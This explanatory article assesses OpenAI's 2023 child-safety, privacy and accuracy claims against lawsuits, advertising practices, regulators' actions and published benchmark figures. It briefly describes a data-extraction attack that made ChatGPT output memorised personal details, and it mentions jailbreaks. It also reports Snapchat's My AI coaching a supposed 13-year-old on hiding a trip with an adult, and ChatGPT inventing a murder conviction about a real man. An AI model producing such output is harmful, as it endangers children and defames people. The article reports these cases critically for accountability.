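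At the end of January 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 13 cases, including Raine, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The cases arise from GPT-4o, according to the *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. They were still unresolved in mid-October, when Tech Justice Law filed four more suits, which it expected to join the coordinated cases. One of the four concerned the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

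On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and without suitable steps to identify which users were children. Florida sued in June, so nine state courts are to consider much the same claims.

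These suits are more relevant to the post than the private ones are, because they concern what OpenAI told the public. Bernard and Hendrix list the company's non-profit status, its pledge of computing power for safety research and its app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings among the challenged assurances. They don't list the 2023 post, though only a search of every complaint could confirm that none quotes it. If a court finds that OpenAI took no reasonable steps to identify children, that will count against the company's statement that protecting them was a "critical focus", even if the state never cites the post.

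### Adult content: a change that did not happen

In October 2025 Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for verified adults. "We are not the elected moral police of the world," he wrote. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get past the age check, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach", The Decoder reported.

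OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company said it first wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). As of September, the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

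If OpenAI had gone ahead, it would have changed its policy without breaching it, since it did not promise in the post to keep the ban. It would have breached the policy if it had acted against the ban while still claiming to follow it, for instance by quietly letting paying customers generate pornography in 2023. Parents who chose ChatGPT because of the ban could still fairly have been angry about the change.

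The planned adult mode would have made errors in the age check more serious, though. A 12% miss rate is already a problem when the missed teenagers get an ordinary chatbot. With adult mode on, the same error rate could have given millions of them access to erotic chats, and OpenAI would then have had trouble defending its statements about protecting children.

### What "82% less likely" means

The 82% figure comes from the GPT-4 Technical Report, which OpenAI published with the model in March 2023. It is a relative reduction, meaning that GPT-4 answered 18% as many requests for disallowed content as GPT-3.5 did. OpenAI's post doesn't give GPT-3.5's rate, so readers can't calculate from the post how often GPT-4 answered such requests.

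Two invented starting points show the difference.

| Invented example | GPT-3.5 answers, per 100 banned requests | GPT-4 answers, per 100 banned requests | Fewer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low starting rate | 10 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| High starting rate | 50 | 9 | 41 |

Both rows show an 82% reduction, but in the second, GPT-4 still answers almost as many banned requests as GPT-3.5 did in the first. The post does not give the number of banned requests GPT-4 still answers, which is what a parent would care about most.

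The technical report is more informative. It charts the rates for disallowed requests and gives figures for a separate test, in which GPT-3.5 produced toxic language 6.48% of the time and GPT-4 0.73%. OpenAI acknowledged in the report that people could still get banned answers with "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. The rates for disallowed requests also depend on which requests OpenAI chose, and outsiders would need the full set to repeat that test.

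The report also states that on sensitive requests, a category that includes medical advice and self-harm, GPT-4 followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often than GPT-3.5. OpenAI left this figure out of the post. It is a smaller improvement in the area where the later lawsuits allege the worst harm. The figure is not direct evidence about those cases, which concern GPT-4o, a later model, and often involve long conversations.

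### Counting reports of abuse images

The post's statement about reporting abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) covers only "known" material. Services detect known images by comparing a digital fingerprint of each upload with fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified, so this method cannot find new ones. US law already requires online services to report such material once they know of it, but not to search for it, so the searching is the voluntary part of OpenAI's statement.

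OpenAI sent 947 child exploitation reports in the first half of 2024, according to the December 2025 WIRED article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. OpenAI counted 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier.

These numbers are good evidence that OpenAI runs a large detection and reporting system. They cannot show how much material the system misses or whether abuse on OpenAI's platforms is growing. OpenAI attributed the 2025 jump to more review capacity, more products that accept images and more users, any of which would raise the count even if each user's behaviour stayed the same. The totals also cover more than the post did, since OpenAI reports child endangerment as well as images. They include follow-up reports on serious cases and sometimes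 count the same image or user more than once.

A large number of reports can still be of little use to investigators. NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, but 1.1 million of them came from Amazon AI Services and "contained no actionable information", NCMEC wrote in *The Work Never Stops* (2026). OpenAI could make its figures more useful by separating uploads from attempts to generate abuse images, and by publishing how many of its reports NCMEC could act on.

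### A 13-year-old on Snapchat

The claim about developers can be checked against a test done weeks before the post appeared. In February 2023 Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. In March Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology, tested it by posing as a 13-year-old girl planning a trip with a 31-year-old man she had met on the app. My AI advised her on how to hide the trip from her parents and, with some caution, on her first sexual experience.

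An ordinary filter for adult content could easily let such answers through, because they need not be explicit. The age of the person asking made them dangerous, and Snapchat had its users' dates of birth. In early April, Snapchat's owner, Snap, said that My AI would start taking users' ages into account.

The episode supports OpenAI's argument that safeguards should be tailored to each product, as it said it was doing with Khan Academy. It also shows what could happen when OpenAI supplied a model to a teenagers' app before finishing the stricter settings it was "working on". The case does not contradict the post, which did not claim that those settings existed, but Khan Academy was the only example OpenAI gave parents.

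People still dispute how much of the blame belongs to OpenAI and how much to the developer. In its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center accused OpenAI of giving other companies "the means and instrumentalities" for unfair and deceptive practices. OpenAI has continued to add help for developers. In November 2026 it released a new tool for detecting abuse images, along with practical guidance, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Such a tool would not have caught My AI's answers, which contained no images.

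## Checking the claims about privacy and accuracy

The statement in the April 2023 post that has most clearly become outdated is "We don't use data for selling our services, advertising, or building profiles of people." In January 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), that it would test adverts in ChatGPT, and the test began in the United States on 9 February. By the end of August the adverts were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October the company reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and that it was extending the system to 89 countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

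### What OpenAI now uses data for

OpenAI shows adverts to people on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, but not to accounts it believes belong to minors. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that OpenAI chooses adverts based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their responses to earlier adverts. Someone looking for recipes, for example, may see an advert for meal kits. If users switch off personalisation, OpenAI stops using their other chats but still matches adverts to the current one. To avoid adverts altogether, they have to pay for a more expensive plan or accept fewer messages and tools on the free one.

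Advertisers supply data too. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reported that they can target people by email address, phone number or a phone's unique identifier, which Cox's outlet, 404 Media, had run two campaigns in ChatGPT to find out. An advertiser uploads a list, OpenAI checks it against ChatGPT accounts, and the people it finds become eligible to see the advert (Dellinger, *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours, requires at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can target them, and does not reveal who matched, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026). OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) also bar lists bought from data brokers and data on sensitive subjects such as health and religion.

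OpenAI says in its *US privacy policy* (2026) that advertisers may tell it what people have bought from them, which helps it measure whether the adverts work. PPC Land (2026) reported that this disclosure was new in the 30 April version. But Wigington Intelligence's *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy* quotes the same sentence from the February version, so OpenAI probably added it around the time the adverts began.

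The company also uses personal data to sell its own products. It gives selected partners, such as social networks, a person's cookie ID, IP address, or scrambled email address or phone number, which the partners match to their own users. OpenAI's example is showing an advert for its Pro plan to someone on the free plan. The Keyword reported that OpenAI had turned marketing cookies on by default for free users, who can opt out.

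Whether OpenAI builds "profiles" depends on what the word means. The settings screen it published at launch has an entry called "Interests", and users can view the topics OpenAI uses to choose their adverts. In the ordinary sense of the word, a list of someone's interests kept to decide what to show them is a profile.

OpenAI may also be collecting information from outside ChatGPT. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, found that code on advertisers' websites tells OpenAI which pages people visit and includes an identifier that OpenAI can connect to their ChatGPT account. Buchodi reproduced this on one phone and compared the result with several months of traffic from 936 advertisers' trackers. This is the work of one independent researcher, but others can repeat it because Buchodi published the technical steps.

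### True in 2023, but not now

The sentence was fairly accurate in April 2023. ChatGPT had no adverts, and before it turned to advertising, OpenAI said it would earn its revenue from people and businesses who paid for premium services. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to remove private data from its models where feasible*, an article about the post, called the part about selling services "debatable", because OpenAI charges for ChatGPT, which works partly on the basis of personal information. That reading stretches the words, since using conversations to improve a product is different from using them to find buyers for it.

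As a description of OpenAI today, the sentence is false on any natural reading, because OpenAI now uses people's conversations with ChatGPT to choose adverts. "Data" has to include those conversations because they are the post's very next example, although OpenAI could try to read the word narrowly, since the previous sentence is about the text used to train its models. OpenAI also made a version of the claim that is harder to read narrowly, because chats are user content. As late as October 2024, it wrote on a help page that it did not "use or share user content for marketing or advertising purposes", as EPIC noted in its complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator.

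In response to worries about the adverts, OpenAI says it keeps conversations private from advertisers, never sells them users' data, and lets people turn personalisation off. These measures limit what advertisers can learn, but the 2023 sentence was about what OpenAI itself does with the data.

A recent product makes even the narrower assurance harder to assess. OpenAI says advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. In October 2026 the advertising company StackAdapt began letting brands find people who had seen their ChatGPT adverts and show them more adverts on television and other websites. Rijo (2026) reports in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display* that StackAdapt did not explain how it recognises those people.

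PPC Land compared the new privacy policy with OpenAI's January 2026 promises, not the 2023 post, and found those promises intact "in letter". The post is stricter because it ruled out using data for advertising at all. PPC Land also cited a warning from Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 and compared its course to Facebook's early decisions about advertising.

A company may change its business model, and OpenAI announced this change openly. Its use of older conversations is more awkward, because it can personalise adverts using saved memories, the details ChatGPT keeps about a user between chats, and it mentions no cut-off date. Something a person told ChatGPT in 2024, when OpenAI was still ruling out advertising uses, could therefore influence an advert in 2026. In February 2024, the FTC warned that companies that quietly changed their terms might be acting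 unfairly or deceptively. EPIC cited that warning against OpenAI before there were any adverts.

### What deletion can and cannot do

OpenAI also said that it removed personal information from training data "where feasible" and would "respond to requests" from people who wanted theirs deleted. It did not say how much it removes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is most of this information or very little.

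The second is hard to deliver because of how language models are trained. A program gives the model many passages of text and adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, so that the model predicts the next word slightly better each time. A page containing someone's address changes many parameters by tiny amounts, and millions of other pages change the same ones, so the model has no separate file on that person to delete. If OpenAI deletes the page from its dataset, future models will not learn from it, but the existing model's parameters stay the same. Ginart and colleagues' *Making AI Forget You* (2019), which EPIC quotes, says that for many standard models the only way to remove a person's data completely is to retrain from scratch, which is often impractical.

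An easier remedy is to train the model to refuse questions about private individuals, as OpenAI said it did, or to filter its answers. These methods hide information without removing it, and people can get around them. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and produced passages copied from its training data, including some people's contact details.

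EPIC used this experiment to dispute OpenAI's statement, on a help page, that its models do not "contain or store copies of information that they learn from". The criticism is fair, since the model had evidently memorised some passages. But EPIC overstates the problem when it says that ChatGPT can "directly access" its training data. A model reproduces a memorised passage from its parameters, without retrieving it from the dataset, so deleting the passage from the dataset would not stop it.

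EPIC also reported that OpenAI's data removal form listed 35 countries in October 2024, and that the United States was not among them. Applicants had to provide evidence such as the relevant prompts, screenshots and sworn statements, and OpenAI warned that it might still not delete the data. People could delete their own prompts, and those without an account could ask OpenAI to remove information about them that had appeared in ChatGPT's answers. EPIC found no way for people to have their information removed from the training data unless it had first appeared in an answer.

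If EPIC was right, an American who had never used ChatGPT but whose address was in the training data had little to gain from asking OpenAI to delete it. Yet OpenAI wrote in the post about deleting information "from our systems", which most readers would have taken to include the training data.

OpenAI is more candid about these limits in its 2026 policy. It says it removes deleted chats within 30 days, except those it keeps for legal or security reasons or has already separated from the user's account to improve its models. If ChatGPT makes false statements about someone, OpenAI will consider a request for correction or removal in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

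EPIC cites the 2023 post only once, in a footnote. It uses the post's openness about hallucinations as evidence that OpenAI knew its models were flawed and supplied them to other companies anyway. EPIC does not present the post as a broken promise, and its claims of deception rest mainly on OpenAI's help pages and privacy policy.

### What the regulators did

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, complained to the FTC on 30 March 2023, six days before the post. It asked the regulator to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of GPT-4. In November it filed a 37-page supplement that, it says, "calls attention to OpenAI's failure to uphold commitments". CAIDP does not specify those commitments in its summary, *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023), so the summary alone is not evidence that OpenAI broke any promise in the post.

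The FTC opened an investigation in July 2023 and sent OpenAI a long demand for information about consumer complaints, how it used and protected personal data, and how it filtered and audited its models' answers. CAIDP says the demand closely follows its own complaint, though it has an interest in saying so. When EPIC filed its complaint fifteen months later, it described the FTC's investigation as ongoing and cited no finding. Without a finding, we know what the FTC was worried about, but little about whether OpenAI had done wrong.

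In December 2024, Italy's Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found against OpenAI on three grounds also raised in its 2023 order (legal basis, openness and age checks) and for failing to notify it of the March 2023 leak. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate. The Rome court later annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds, so the findings carry no penalty, but the annulment does not show that OpenAI had complied with the law.

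The European privacy group noyb has focused on false statements about real people. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking everything else ChatGPT said about the person.

In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, about a far more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number of children. noyb argued that European law requires personal data to be accurate, and that a general warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes is not enough. OpenAI said the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since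 improved by adding web search. Search may well produce a better answer the next time someone asks about him, but it does not change what the underlying model learned.

### Where "40% more likely" came from

In the post, OpenAI's main evidence of progress on accuracy was that GPT-4 was "40% more likely to produce factual content than GPT-3.5". The GPT-4 Technical Report put the improvement at 19 percentage points on an internal test of questions designed to make models fail.

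The 19-point and 40% figures can describe the same result. If GPT-3.5 got 47.5% of the answers right and GPT-4 got 66.5%, GPT-4 scored 19 points higher, which is 40% of 47.5. These scores are calculated from OpenAI's two figures, assuming both come from the same test, which is likely but not certain.

Like the 82% figure for banned requests, the 40% figure depends on the starting score. If a model had started at 76%, the same 19-point gain would have made it only 25% more likely to be right. OpenAI could just as accurately have said that GPT-4 still missed about a third of the questions, which would have sounded much less impressive. The questions were deliberately hard, so GPT-4 probably did better on ordinary ones, but the 40% figure doesn't measure how often users should expect a false answer.

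### Newer models that did worse

OpenAI's later system cards do give hallucination rates, which did not always fall. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It tested them on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, and compared them with o1, an earlier model of the same kind.

| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate |
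|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 gave more correct answers than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI said this was because o3 makes more claims overall, which leads to both more correct claims and more incorrect ones. It attributed o4-mini's result partly to the model's size, since smaller models have less world knowledge.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 4.8% of GPT-5's answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT use contained a major factual error when it used its slower reasoning mode, against 22% for o3. The 4.8% is not directly comparable with o3's 33% on PersonQA, because the models in the GPT-5 test could search the web and answered ordinary user prompts, while PersonQA tests what a model remembers about particular people. PersonQA results can also differ between system cards. OpenAI gave o1's hallucination rate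 on the test as 20% in February 2025 and as 16% two months later.

Counting only correct answers can also hide a large improvement. OpenAI's researchers gave an example in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 52%. By correct answers alone, the older model looks slightly better, although it gave a false answer almost three times as often. The post's 40% figure has the same weakness, since it measures the increase in correct answers but not how often GPT-4 was wrong when it could have admitted that it did not know.
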